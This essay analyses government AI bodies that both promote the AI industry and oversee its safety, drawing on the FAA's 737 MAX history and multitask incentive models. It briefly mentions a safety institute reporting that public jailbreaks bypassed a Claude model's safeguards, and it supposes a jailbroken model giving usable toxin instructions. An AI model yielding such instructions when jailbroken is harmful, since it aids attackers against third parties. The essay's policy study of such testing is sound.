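# Combined innovation-promotion and safety mandates in government AI bodies

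## What is a combined mandate, and which AI bodies have one?

A government body has a combined mandate when a law or a minister gives it the tasks of both helping an industry grow and finding and limiting the risks of what that industry makes. From 1958 to 1996, for example, American law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe, and people who want the two tasks kept apart often cite that case. Many governments now want an AI industry but worry about its products, and they often make the same ministry responsible for both promotion and safety.

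Promotion here means government work meant to expand an industry, its products or their use, such as grants for start-ups or diplomacy against foreign rules. Oversight means government work meant to find and limit an industry's risks. It ranges from laboratory tests to fines, so a body can do oversight without the power to forbid anything. AI safety institutes, the state-backed technical bodies that test advanced models, usually lack that power. The opposite of a combined mandate is separation of functions, where promotion and oversight go to different bodies, or to units of one body with separate heads, budgets and reporting lines.

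### Four ways to combine the tasks

- A legislature can write two equal purposes into one statute. Article 1 of South Korea's AI law, in the translation published as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), joins the protection of human rights and dignity to the strengthening of national competitiveness.
- It can add a secondary growth duty to an existing regulator. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, whose online-safety powers reach some AI chatbots, must have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth.
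- A government can put a safety body under a ministry whose job is growth. The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models and wrote guidance, began in November 2023 inside the Department of Commerce, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recounts.
- It can give one office a task list that mixes both. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the EU's AI Office investigates breaches of the AI rules and also supports faster roll-out of AI for the sake of competitiveness and growth.

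These put pressure on officials in different ways. A purpose clause affects how people read the rest of a law, so a Korean firm can argue that a strict reading of a safety duty defeats the act's aim. A growth duty is weaker on paper, since a regulator can have regard to growth and still decide against it. A safety body under a growth ministry may have no conflicting text, and the pressure comes through appointments and money. With a mixed list, the conflict is usually over which tasks get staff. The EU decision does not rank the AI Office's tasks, and it funds the office's operations from the Digital Europe Programme, which also pays for AI uptake.

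The types overlap, and a body can move between them. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, around the time of an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the center, lists its current tasks on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include voluntary tests for dangerous capabilities and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The American body therefore now has a mixed task list as well as a growth ministry above it. Singapore's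 Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also fits more than one type. The functions in its founding statute, quoted in Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*, begin with the industry's competitiveness and go on to the regulation of telecoms and media.

### What a conflict of purpose does at each grade of oversight

The kind of oversight the body does matters a good deal. The kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest, are measuring, advising, setting standards, licensing and penalising.

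A body that only measures has no power to approve or block a dangerous product, but it can look less hard, pick convenient tests, soften a finding or withhold it. Outsiders will rarely notice, since a missing finding looks just like a clean result, so the rules on publication are important. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) described agreements that give the American center privileged access to models before and after release, with confidential sharing of the results so that developers can improve their safeguards. A House bill would give the center its own statute. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, and no government could use what a company hands over to regulate the company's related activity.

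The secrecy is reasonable in that a developer is unlikely to give a tester access to an unreleased model if the tester may soon publish its weaknesses. But it also leaves outsiders with little chance of telling a softened report from a full one. Still, the institute did publish unwelcome results from inside the Commerce Department. Brookings notes that in November 2024 the institute reported that publicly available "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) worked on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

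Fewer people read advice than published test results, so fewer can catch a distortion. If the testers' advice reaches the head of government through a ministry responsible for economic growth, that ministry can remove unwelcome findings before anyone else sees them. The House bill offers a way around this by allowing the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office.

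A lenient standard does wider damage than a single lenient test report because it reaches every firm that adopts it and may last for years, though people can at least read a standard and complain about it. Standards also serve trade as well as safety. CAISI has to help industry develop voluntary standards and work with NIST staff towards American dominance of international ones, and a standard that suits American firms helps achieve that dominance whether or not it is strict. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes a scheme under which a subsidiary of IMDA will accredit firms that test AI products. Lax accreditation there would weaken many tests at once.

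A licensing body can approve a product it should refuse. Buyers who would otherwise have been careful then relax because the state has approved it. The FAA, which certifies aircraft, is the familiar example.

When a body that can impose penalties chooses not to, it is hard to tell from outside why. South Korea's science ministry both promotes the AI industry and enforces the AI law. The highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), and the government will impose none for at least a year from January 2026. Offences include refusing a government inspection (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Lee gives the EU act's top fine as €35 million (large firms can face more, because the cap rises with turnover).

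A ministry would probably behave like this if it put its industry first, but also if its rules were unfinished and firms were unprepared. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The grace period is better evidence of a conflict than the size of the fine, because the ministry proposed the grace period, while the legislature set the fine. But it remains weak evidence until the ministry either starts fining firms in 2027 or extends the grace period.

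### What exactly do governments promote?

"Promoting AI" can mean at least four things, and some of them collide with safety much harder than others.

A body with a combined mandate can be charged with promoting the firms themselves. In the amended text of the Korean act listed under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the chapter just before the one on safety duties has articles on helping small companies, start-ups and regional AI clusters. A body that has backed particular firms has the most to lose from a bad finding about them.

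Promoting adoption, meaning the spread of AI through the economy, gives a body less reason to favor a particular developer, because buyers can often use another model if one fails a test. NIST's March briefing put diffusion and adoption at the top of the American center's focus areas, and described roundtables on what keeps health care, finance and education from using AI. In Singapore, IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* describes products that the authority develops to speed up access to AI and its adoption.

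National competitiveness is harder to reconcile with caution. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents AI as a race that the country intends to win, and the official title of the House bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), gives continued American leadership as the reason for having a center. In a race, even a well-founded delay counts as a loss unless rivals slow down too. Competition also gives a country reason to welcome the discovery of flaws in foreign models but not in its own.

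The Korean act's title also refers to trust in the product. A government can raise trust by making products more trustworthy or by simply reassuring people. Making products trustworthy is close to oversight, but reassurance can work against it, because even a correct warning lowers trust in the short run.

### Does safety promote adoption?

Officials commonly answer that promoting innovation and ensuring safety mostly do not conflict, because people buy what they trust and safety work earns that trust. Brookings argued in March 2025 that companies which rush untrustworthy models to market scare customers away. The reasoning is sensible enough. Buyers cannot easily see whether a model is secure or reliable, and if they cannot tell good models from bad, they will hold back from both. A credible tester can show them which models are good, so careful developers gain customers. NIST has done this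 for facial recognition since 2017. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, NIST ranks them by accuracy across sex, age and racial background, and buyers compare the results.

The market argument holds when the buyer suffers from the defect and can see the test result. An airport that buys a poor face-matching system will soon have queues. But most of the serious risks that Brookings lists would harm people other than the buyer. They include help for non-experts who want to make biological or chemical weapons, cheap disinformation, and stronger cyberattacks. A law firm that pays for a chatbot loses little when a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack, so it will not pay much extra for a model that refuses to help. The market argument is therefore weakest for these harms, which give governments their best reason to test.

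Promoting innovation and ensuring safety can also conflict over when to release a model. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on the first of the month, and in the last week government testers find that a simple jailbreak makes it give usable instructions for making a toxin. Fixing the fault and retesting will take six weeks.

The developer loses six weeks of sales. Adoption hardly changes, because customers keep using the models they have. Competitiveness suffers if a foreign rival launches during the delay. Trust may rise, but only if the public learns what happened, which a confidential agreement may prevent. Over a long enough period the whole industry could still gain, because one AI-assisted attack might set adoption back further than many delays would. But that gain is uncertain and may come under a different minister, while the lost weeks are certain and the developer will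 complain about them. An official with both tasks has to weigh the six-week delay against the launch, whereas one with only the safety task can just ask for the delay.

Testers without enforcement power rarely face the choice as sharply, because they cannot delay a release. OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model on December 5, 2024, and the US institute published its "pre-deployment" evaluation on December 18. The testers may have shared findings with the company privately, but early customers had the model for nearly two weeks before they could read the report.

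### A technical institute inside a business ministry

Under this definition, it is unclear whether a purely technical institute has a combined mandate if it does not promote innovation itself but belongs to a ministry that does. The US institute of 2023 was close to this case, and so is the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

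Brookings would keep such testing in NIST, and the facial recognition work is a fair argument that a business ministry can host honest measurement. The 2025 renaming of the American institute is weak evidence for the same view. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept ditches safety in AISI rebrand* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, but FedScoop judged on the day of the announcement that its main role looked much the same as before. A ministry's influence would take longer to show.

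The opposing argument is about who would control the center. Under the House bill, the commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the center's director, and the center's publications would go through NIST's internal review. The secretary could order a study of moving the center, but only to another part of the Commerce Department. These provisions don't prove interference, but a secretary could interfere without breaking any rule.

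Strictly speaking, the institute has only an oversight task, and the combined mandate belongs to its parent ministry. The arrangement still counts as a weak form of combined mandate. How weak depends on who can dismiss the institute's head, set its budget and hold back its reports. If a law took all three powers away from the ministry, the result would be close to separation of functions, even if both bodies shared a building. CAISSI is no longer a hard case, because its own tasks now include promotion.

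### The main bodies

Two of the bodies below gained powers only recently. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), announced on July 29 that it had become the country's market surveillance authority for AI. The title of the act that gave it this role, as shown in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), combines market surveillance with the promotion of innovation. *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026) reported that the EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began in August. The information on IMDA's parent ministry is from Lingua Sinica's *Infocomm Media Development Authority*. China divides innovation promotion and safety among several agencies, so it has no single row in the table.

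| Country and body | Parent ministry | Promotion task | Oversight task | Enforcement power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Resist burdensome foreign rules; seek dominance of international standards | Voluntary model tests; guidelines | None |
| United Kingdom: UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None of its own; the ministry has one | Model tests and risk research | None |
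| European Union: AI Office | European Commission's digital department (DG CONNECT) | Faster roll-out of AI; support for start-ups | Investigates breaches of the rules on general-purpose models | Yes, through Commission decisions |
| Germany: Bundesnetzagentur | Federal economy ministry | Trial schemes for new products; advice for small firms | Market surveillance under the EU act | Yes |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | Is itself the ministry | Support for firms, clusters and AI use | Safety and transparency duties; inspections | Yes, with fines on hold until at least January 2027 |
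| Singapore: IMDA | Ministry of Digital Development and Information | Industry competitiveness; AI adoption | AI testing schemes; telecoms and media rules | Yes for telecoms and media; AI testing is voluntary |

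## What did American aviation learn from a regulator that also promoted airlines?

American aviation is weaker evidence for separating promotion from safety than people who cite it tend to assume. A 1958 law gave the FAA both tasks, and Congress rewrote the agency's mandate in 1996, five months after a crash that killed 110 people. Yet the FAA's most notorious failure, its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, came two decades later, and 346 people died in the two crashes that followed. The record is more informative about who does the safety checks, and who investigates when they fail, than about the wording of a mandate.

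### Both tasks in one sentence

The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* created the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first known. The Act listed items that the agency's head had to consider as being in the public interest, but did not rank them. One was regulating air commerce "in such manner as to best promote its development and safety", and the next was "the promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics".

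The promotion task was more than thirty years old by 1958. The *1926 Air Commerce Act* required the commerce secretary to "foster air commerce" by encouraging airports and airways, recommending weather services and studying how the business could grow. The *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* and the 1958 act each included a section titled "Fostering of air commerce". According to the FAA's history, the 1958 act repealed both older acts and divided their functions between the new agency and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines' business side.

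We can only infer from these texts why Congress saw no conflict between promoting aviation and regulating its safety. Much of what the 1926 act called fostering consisted of safety measures, such as proper runways, marked airways and weather forecasts, that also helped airlines sell tickets. When flying was new and frightening, it was natural to treat growth and safety as one job.

In 1958, Congress guarded against some divided loyalties at the agency, but not those of an official who had to promote an industry and police it at the same time. The act barred the agency's head from owning shares in any aviation business. It also provided that military officers on loan to the agency would not take orders from their home departments on agency work, since the armed forces and the airlines used the same airspace.

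A regulator's duties to promote airlines and keep them safe conflict when a safety measure costs airlines money without attracting passengers. Fire protection in cargo holds is an example, since few travellers consider it when choosing a flight.

### ValuJet and the change of wording

On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire shortly after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its cargo hold contained chemical oxygen generators, which become very hot when activated. ValuJet was a young, low-cost, fast-growing airline, and critics asked why the FAA had not supervised it more closely. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts that some critics objected to the agency's two tasks of promoting aviation and regulating its safety.

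Congress responded in October with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate" in *104th Congress Public Law 264*. The heading promises rather more than the section delivers:

| Subject | 1958 wording | Wording since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of safety | None given | "safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Aim of regulation | "best promote its development and safety" | "best promotes safety" |
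| Growth of aviation | "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology" |

Congress put safety first and removed the word "promoting", but it kept "encouraging" and added new technology to the things the agency should encourage. A second provision required the FAA's head to encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce, and there Congress only inserted "safety of" before "air commerce". Both provisions are still in force, and the second, in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, still has a heading that begins "Promotion of civil aeronautics". The FAA therefore still has a combined mandate, though one that ranks safety first. Congress did not move promotion to another agency, although the American government did so for nuclear power and offshore oil.

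In their conference report, the House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, the negotiators who merged the House and Senate bills wrote that they wanted to make clear that safety and security were the FAA's highest priority. They did not intend the provision to require any change in the agency's organization or functions. They included it to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety. The House bill would have removed the promotion language from the second provision too, but the negotiators chose the Senate's milder text.

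The repeal is poor evidence that the old mandate caused the crash. Legislators want to act after a disaster, and changing the wording of a law is easy. Congress also passed the new law ten months before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported its findings in August 1997. The NTSB blamed the contractor that had prepared the generators for shipping, the airline, and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

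Even this last finding leaves open whether the duty to promote airlines influenced the FAA. If the FAA held back because of the cost to airlines, that duty may have been the reason. But a regulator without it would also have weighed the cost of the equipment against the lives it might save. We would need to know how FAA officials argued about the rule to tell these explanations apart, and the statute doesn't record that.

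### How Boeing's employees came to check a Boeing aircraft

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

The fullest official account of the approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Much of it concerns delegation, the practice of letting a manufacturer's employees do certification work on the government's behalf. It works roughly like this:

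1. Congress permits it. The 1958 act already had a section on delegating powers to private persons. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, and a manufacturer's own engineers know the product best. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too.
2. The FAA authorizes a company. Under a program that it set up in 2005, called Organization Designation Authorization, the manufacturer forms a unit of its own employees who may act for the FAA. At the time of the MAX they had the title of authorized representatives.
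3. For each aircraft, the FAA decides which checks to keep and which to hand over. The idea is that it keeps whatever is new or critical to safety and delegates the routine parts.
4. The company tests the design against the rules, and the representatives judge whether the delegated parts comply.
5. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, with most attention to the riskier items, and issues the certificate.

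In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was approved, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. That share was not unusual, since in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

The third step is the weak point because the FAA can only keep the risky items if it knows which ones they are, and it learns that largely from the manufacturer. On the MAX, the important item was flight software called MCAS. Boeing added it because the plane's larger engines, in a new position, made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

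The committee's staff traced how this got past the FAA. In June 2013 Boeing employees noted that if they emphasized MCAS as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

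In March 2016 two Boeing executives approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surfaces at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

All of this could have happened even if the FAA had not wanted to help Boeing. A regulator with only a safety mandate would also have missed a danger that nobody told it about. But it might have been slower to delegate so many tasks or quicker to ask questions, and the committee faulted the FAA for asking too few.

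### How close was the FAA to Boeing?

The House committee concluded that the FAA suffered from regulatory capture, meaning that it served the industry it oversees more than the public. The committee's most direct evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The FAA also excused the MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system, common in new aircraft types since 1982, after Boeing argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive.

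A contractor surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff and delivered a draft in February 2020. In that survey, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% objected to how it delegated certification work. Among respondents in the service that certifies aircraft, 54% objected to the delegation and 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Boeing had surveyed its own authorized representatives in November 2016, and 39% of respondents had felt "undue pressure" while 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

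The Boeing survey is better evidence than the FAA survey because Boeing's representatives answered almost two years before the first crash, and to their own employer. The FAA's staff answered after two crashes and a year of bad press, when they had good reason to think worse of their managers. The report is also somewhat less reliable because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it with hindsight. But it draws on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and the emails and meeting notes it quotes date from before the crashes.

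Whatever the right word for the relationship, it existed under a statute that had put safety first for twenty years.

### What pushed the agency, if not its mandate?

Some of the pressure on the FAA came from Congress, which in 2012 required the agency to work with industry on complaints about the certification process. The FAA set up a committee chaired jointly by one of its own managers and a Boeing employee from the delegation program. On the committee's advice, the agency took steps to expand delegation. A reorganization followed in 2017, and its goals included faster approvals and more predictable schedules. Those goals are reasonable for a government office, but they are also what a manufacturer competing with Airbus would ask for.

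Staffing made things worse. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA from outside, found that the agency had no thorough way to work out how many people it needed to oversee delegated work. Its inspectors often reported paperwork errors instead of dangers. In February 2017, unions representing FAA engineers and safety specialists warned that the office overseeing Boeing was "focused on meeting Boeing certification needs". The unions had jobs to protect, so they were not neutral, but their warning came before either crash.

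On October 5, 2018, Congress added a promotion duty to the section of the U.S. Code that it had amended in 1996. The transportation secretary must "facilitate and vigorously defend approvals" of American aerospace products abroad. Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed 24 days later. The duty came too late to affect the MAX's certification, but it shows how little the 1996 change had settled. In 2024, after the MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to seek safety agreements with other countries, partly to secure access to foreign markets for American manufacturers.

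The accident figures offer only weak support for the 1996 wording. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in twenty years, a period that began soon after the rewrite. But delegation also grew in those years, so one could use the same figures to argue that delegation was safe. The figures also exclude the MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines flying an aircraft that the FAA had approved.

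A safety-first clause is probably still worth having, because engineers can cite it when they object to a design. But managers overruled the engineers on the rudder cables and the lightning protection while the clause was in force. The clause seems to have mattered less than who employs the people doing the checks, how many inspectors oversee them, and what Congress complains about.

### An investigator outside the regulator

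American aviation also separated accident investigation from safety regulation, a change that gets less attention in arguments about mandates. A regulator that investigates a crash may have to decide whether its own approval was at fault. Under the 1958 act, the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated civil accidents and the FAA could only take part. But the board had a conflict of interest too, because Congress had also told it to promote civil aeronautics. In 1967 the new NTSB took over investigations. It was at first part of the same department as the FAA, and Congress made it independent in the mid-1970s.

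The NTSB cannot write safety rules or ground an aircraft. It investigates accidents, publishes their causes and makes recommendations, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. It named the FAA's failings after the ValuJet crash, when Congress had only just reworded the agency's dual mandate. In September 2019, six months after the second MAX crash, it published recommendations on the assumptions behind safety assessments and on how pilots cope with several alerts at once. By then, the law had made safety the FAA's first priority for almost 23 years. The NTSB was useful under both versions of the mandate, which is good reason to think its value does not depend on the wording.

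However, an accident investigator usually starts work after people have died, and the regulator can reject its advice. In 1988, eight years before the ValuJet crash, the NTSB recommended fire detection and suppression for cargo holds like the one on that plane.

Auditors can examine a regulator's oversight before an accident happens. In November 2011, seven years before the Lion Air crash, the inspector general reported that the FAA had not properly trained its engineers to enforce the rules under the delegation program, and that some FAA offices were not dealing with company representatives who performed badly. The FAA went on to expand the program.

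## Why might a body with both tasks neglect safety?

The usual argument for taking promotion away from a safety regulator does not require anyone to be corrupt or careless. It has four steps:

1. Promotion and safety work compete for the same staff, hours and money.
2. Outsiders can see the results of promotion more easily than the results of safety work.
3. Ministers, legislators and future employers reward officials for the results they can see.
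4. Officials therefore shift their effort towards promotion, and safety work shrinks.

Economists have worked out how the conclusion follows if the other three claims are true. Whether they are true is more open to dispute.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer gives one worker several tasks but can measure only some of them. Its opening example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Under such a scheme, teachers will spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also shifts their effort from one duty to another.

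In the model, the employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for the measured result of each task. Suppose the worker minds only the total number of hours, whichever task they go to. Call the hours on the two tasks t₁ and t₂, the bonuses per hour a₁ and a₂, and the worker's cost of effort C. The worker then chooses the hours that maximize

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

The fixed salary doesn't affect the choice. Moving one hour from the second task to the first leaves the total hours, and so the cost, unchanged, but changes the worker's bonus by a₁ − a₂. If a₁ is larger, the worker gains from every hour moved and will move them all to the first task. The worker will do both tasks only if the next hour pays the same on each.

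An employer who can measure only one of a worker's two tasks should be wary of paying a bonus for it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract has no bonus for speed, because even a small one would draw all of the builder's attention away from careful work.

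The model fits a government body if "bonus" covers anything an official gains from a result, such as praise, a better post or a bigger budget.

### An official with 100 hours

Suppose an official has 100 hours to divide between promotion and safety. An hour of promotion is worth 1 point to the public, and the official always gets credit for it. An hour of safety work is worth 3 points, but superiors notice it only one time in five, so it earns the official 0.6 points on average. Every hour moved from safety to promotion therefore gains the official 0.4 points. An official who cares only about credit will spend all 100 hours on promotion, and the public will get 100 points instead of a possible 300. An official who also cares about safety for its own sake will do the same unless that concern is worth more than 0.4 points an hour.

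The example assumes, without explaining why, that safety work earns little credit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an unreliable measure makes the worker's pay uncertain. Workers dislike this uncertainty, so the employer chooses to pay less for the task that is hard to measure.

The all-or-nothing result depends on each hour being worth as much as the last. That is unrealistic, because the first safety checks tend to catch the most obvious faults and the first grants go to the best projects. A more realistic example has the value of an extra hour on each task fall steadily to zero over 100 hours, starting from 1 point for promotion and 3 for safety. The official then stops adding promotion hours when the next one would earn no more than an hour of safety work. This happens after 62.5 hours, when the next hour of either kind would earn the official 0.375 points. Safety gets the other 37.5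 hours, which is half of what would be best for the public.

Measuring safety work better has different effects in the two versions. With constant returns, the official's hours don't change until superiors notice safety work more than one time in three, and then the official switches to it completely. Every improvement in measurement shifts some hours to safety if returns are diminishing.

Staff in a separate safety office have no promotion work to turn to, so receiving little credit for safety cannot lead them to switch tasks, although it may make them work less hard. The number of safety hours depends on whoever sets the two offices' budgets. The table shows the results with diminishing returns, assuming everyone works the budgeted hours.

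| Arrangement | Promotion hours | Safety hours | Points for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official; superiors notice safety work one time in five | 62.5 | 37.5 | 134.4 |
| One official; superiors notice it two times in five | 45.5 | 54.5 | 154.1 |
| Separate offices with equal budgets | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Separate offices, with little money for safety | 85 | 15 | 90.5 |
| Best possible division | 25 | 75 | 162.5 |

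An underfunded safety office does worse than one official with both tasks. Underfunding is a real risk because the people who set budgets also see the results of promotion more easily than those of safety work. A legislature that would have praised an official for promoting AI may well give a separate promotion office plenty of money and the safety office very little.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer dividing many tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the work that is hard to measure. This supports separate jobs more than separate agencies. Two units within one body would be enough, provided that the promotion unit could not borrow the safety unit's staff.

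A cheaper remedy is to reward promoting innovation less. In the version with constant returns, if the official earned less than 0.6 points per hour of promoting innovation, they would spend all 100 hours on safety.

### Do the two tasks compete?

Work on one task sometimes makes the other easier, as Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge. If teaching basic skills also made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, there would be more reason to reward test scores. Likewise, an official who has helped AI firms with export rules may know whom to ask when a test result looks odd. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one agency can do better than two if its competing missions need coordination, even though combining them makes its priorities less clear.

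Even when both tasks use the same knowledge, they still compete for officials' time. They can also conflict directly. A safety check that delays a product launch undoes some of the promotion work, so the official may lose more credit for promotion than the check earned. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that, across a broad set of American federal agencies, staff in agencies that had to support and restrain the same targets were generally less sure how their work served the agency's goals. The tasks probably compete most when a decision is due, and least while officials are still learning about the industry.

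### Is promotion easier to see?

Promotion is also hard to measure. A start-up that received a grant might have done just as well without it. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) asked who could reliably quantify the US Labor Department's success in promoting the welfare of wage earners. Safety failures, on the other hand, can be obvious without any performance indicator, as the ValuJet crash was.

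Officials get credit for what people notice, and people can notice a grant without any proof that it achieved something. A minister can open a laboratory or announce how many firms received money, but has no similar occasion to mark an accident that didn't happen. A safety failure may also appear only after the officials responsible have left their posts. For example, the first 737 MAX crash came 19 months after the FAA approved the aircraft.

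The claim is stronger for hazards where accidents are very rare or the feared accident has never happened, because it is hard to tell whether a safety office is doing good work or has just been lucky. If accidents are common, everyone can see the success when their number falls.

An agency could try to measure its safety work better. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), a study of American agencies with several goals, explains why many don't. Some results are too subjective to measure, and others are too expensive. In the mid-1980s, for example, a researcher estimated that fully tracking yearly changes in one bird species in one national forest could cost over a million dollars a year. Agencies also can't pay as well as private firms, so they attract staff who believe in a particular mission, and those staff have little reason to develop measures for other goals.

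A poor measure of performance can also do harm, even in an office that works only on safety. If superiors count the faults that inspectors report, inspectors will look for faults that are quick to find. This may be one reason FAA inspectors often reported paperwork errors instead of dangers.

### Why would officials on fixed salaries care?

Most civil servants earn the same whichever task they work on. According to the multitask model, this should keep them from neglecting safety. The Nobel Prize's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), which explains the work for which Holmstrom shared the prize, notes that a fixed salary would lead teachers to balance their effort better. In the model, people do some work without a bonus and don't mind which task it goes to, so they do what the employer asks.

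Tirole's answer is that officials also think about their next job. He used a model that Holmstrom had published in 1982, in which an official's result today, x, is the sum of talent, θ, and effort, e:

x = θ + e

Even on a fixed salary, an official works hard to look talented, because future employers will set pay according to the talent they infer, and they can infer it only from the results of the official's work. This incentive exists only if employers can see those results, and they often cannot when the work prevents accidents.

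Tirole then replaced the sum with a product, x = θe, so that talent affects results only when the official makes an effort. If an official makes no effort on safety, employers can learn nothing about the official's talent from the safety results and have no reason to look at them. But if employers don't look, the official has no reason to make an effort, so the neglect can go on indefinitely. The opposite is also stable, since officials work on safety when employers watch the safety results, and their effort makes the results worth watching. Tirole compares the neglect of safety to students' neglect of Latin when universities select on mathematics grades, although the two subjects are equally difficult and desirable.

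In this model, officials could neglect promotion as easily as safety. Tirole suggests that a law, a forceful leader or the staff's profession may determine which task people watch. He expects lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, to emphasize the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, because each group wants to impress its own profession. A statute that puts safety first might similarly help by focusing officials and their superiors on safety, though the FAA's experience suggests that this effect can be weak.

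Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, extended this work to whole agencies. They found that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders cannot tell which mission it is really pursuing. Tirole's earlier paper helps to explain why. If half the officials in a body concentrate on promotion and half on safety, but nobody outside knows who does which, an official with poor safety results may have been busy with promotion. Outsiders therefore don't fully blame officials for poor safety results or fully credit them for good ones.

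Dewatripont and his co-authors also found that officials have stronger incentives when they specialize, which supports giving each official a single clear task. But the researchers describe a general loss of effort, so a body with both tasks might do promotion badly as well.

Many safety engineers would do careful work even if nobody noticed. Besley and Ghatak (2005) showed in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* that an organization needs weaker rewards when its staff share its mission. Such commitment is probably a large part of why bodies with both tasks do any serious safety work. But these staff don't usually control the budget or make the final decision on a product, as the FAA's specialists found with the 737 MAX.

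### Timber and owls

Biber applied the multitask model to government and concluded that agencies will neglect hard-to-measure goals that interfere with more measurable ones. This can happen even if the industry has no influence over the agency and the agency's officials want what the legislature wants.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Congress originally told it to protect water sources and produce timber. A 1960 law added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish to its goals, and a 1976 law required it to maintain the diversity of plants and animals and protect soil and scenery. Timber is easy to count, but rare animals are much harder to count and scenery is much harder to judge. The goals can also conflict, since a clear-cut forest cannot be a wilderness.

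The Forest Service nevertheless increased timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s, often doing great damage to the environment. In the 1970s wildlife biologists warned that logging in the Pacific Northwest threatened the spotted owl, which lives in old forests, but the agency was slow to collect information about it. In a 1990 survey, the agency's employees said it concentrated heavily on timber. Its priorities changed more substantially in the later 1980s and the 1990s, after it hired people from a wider range of professions and faced lawsuits over endangered species.

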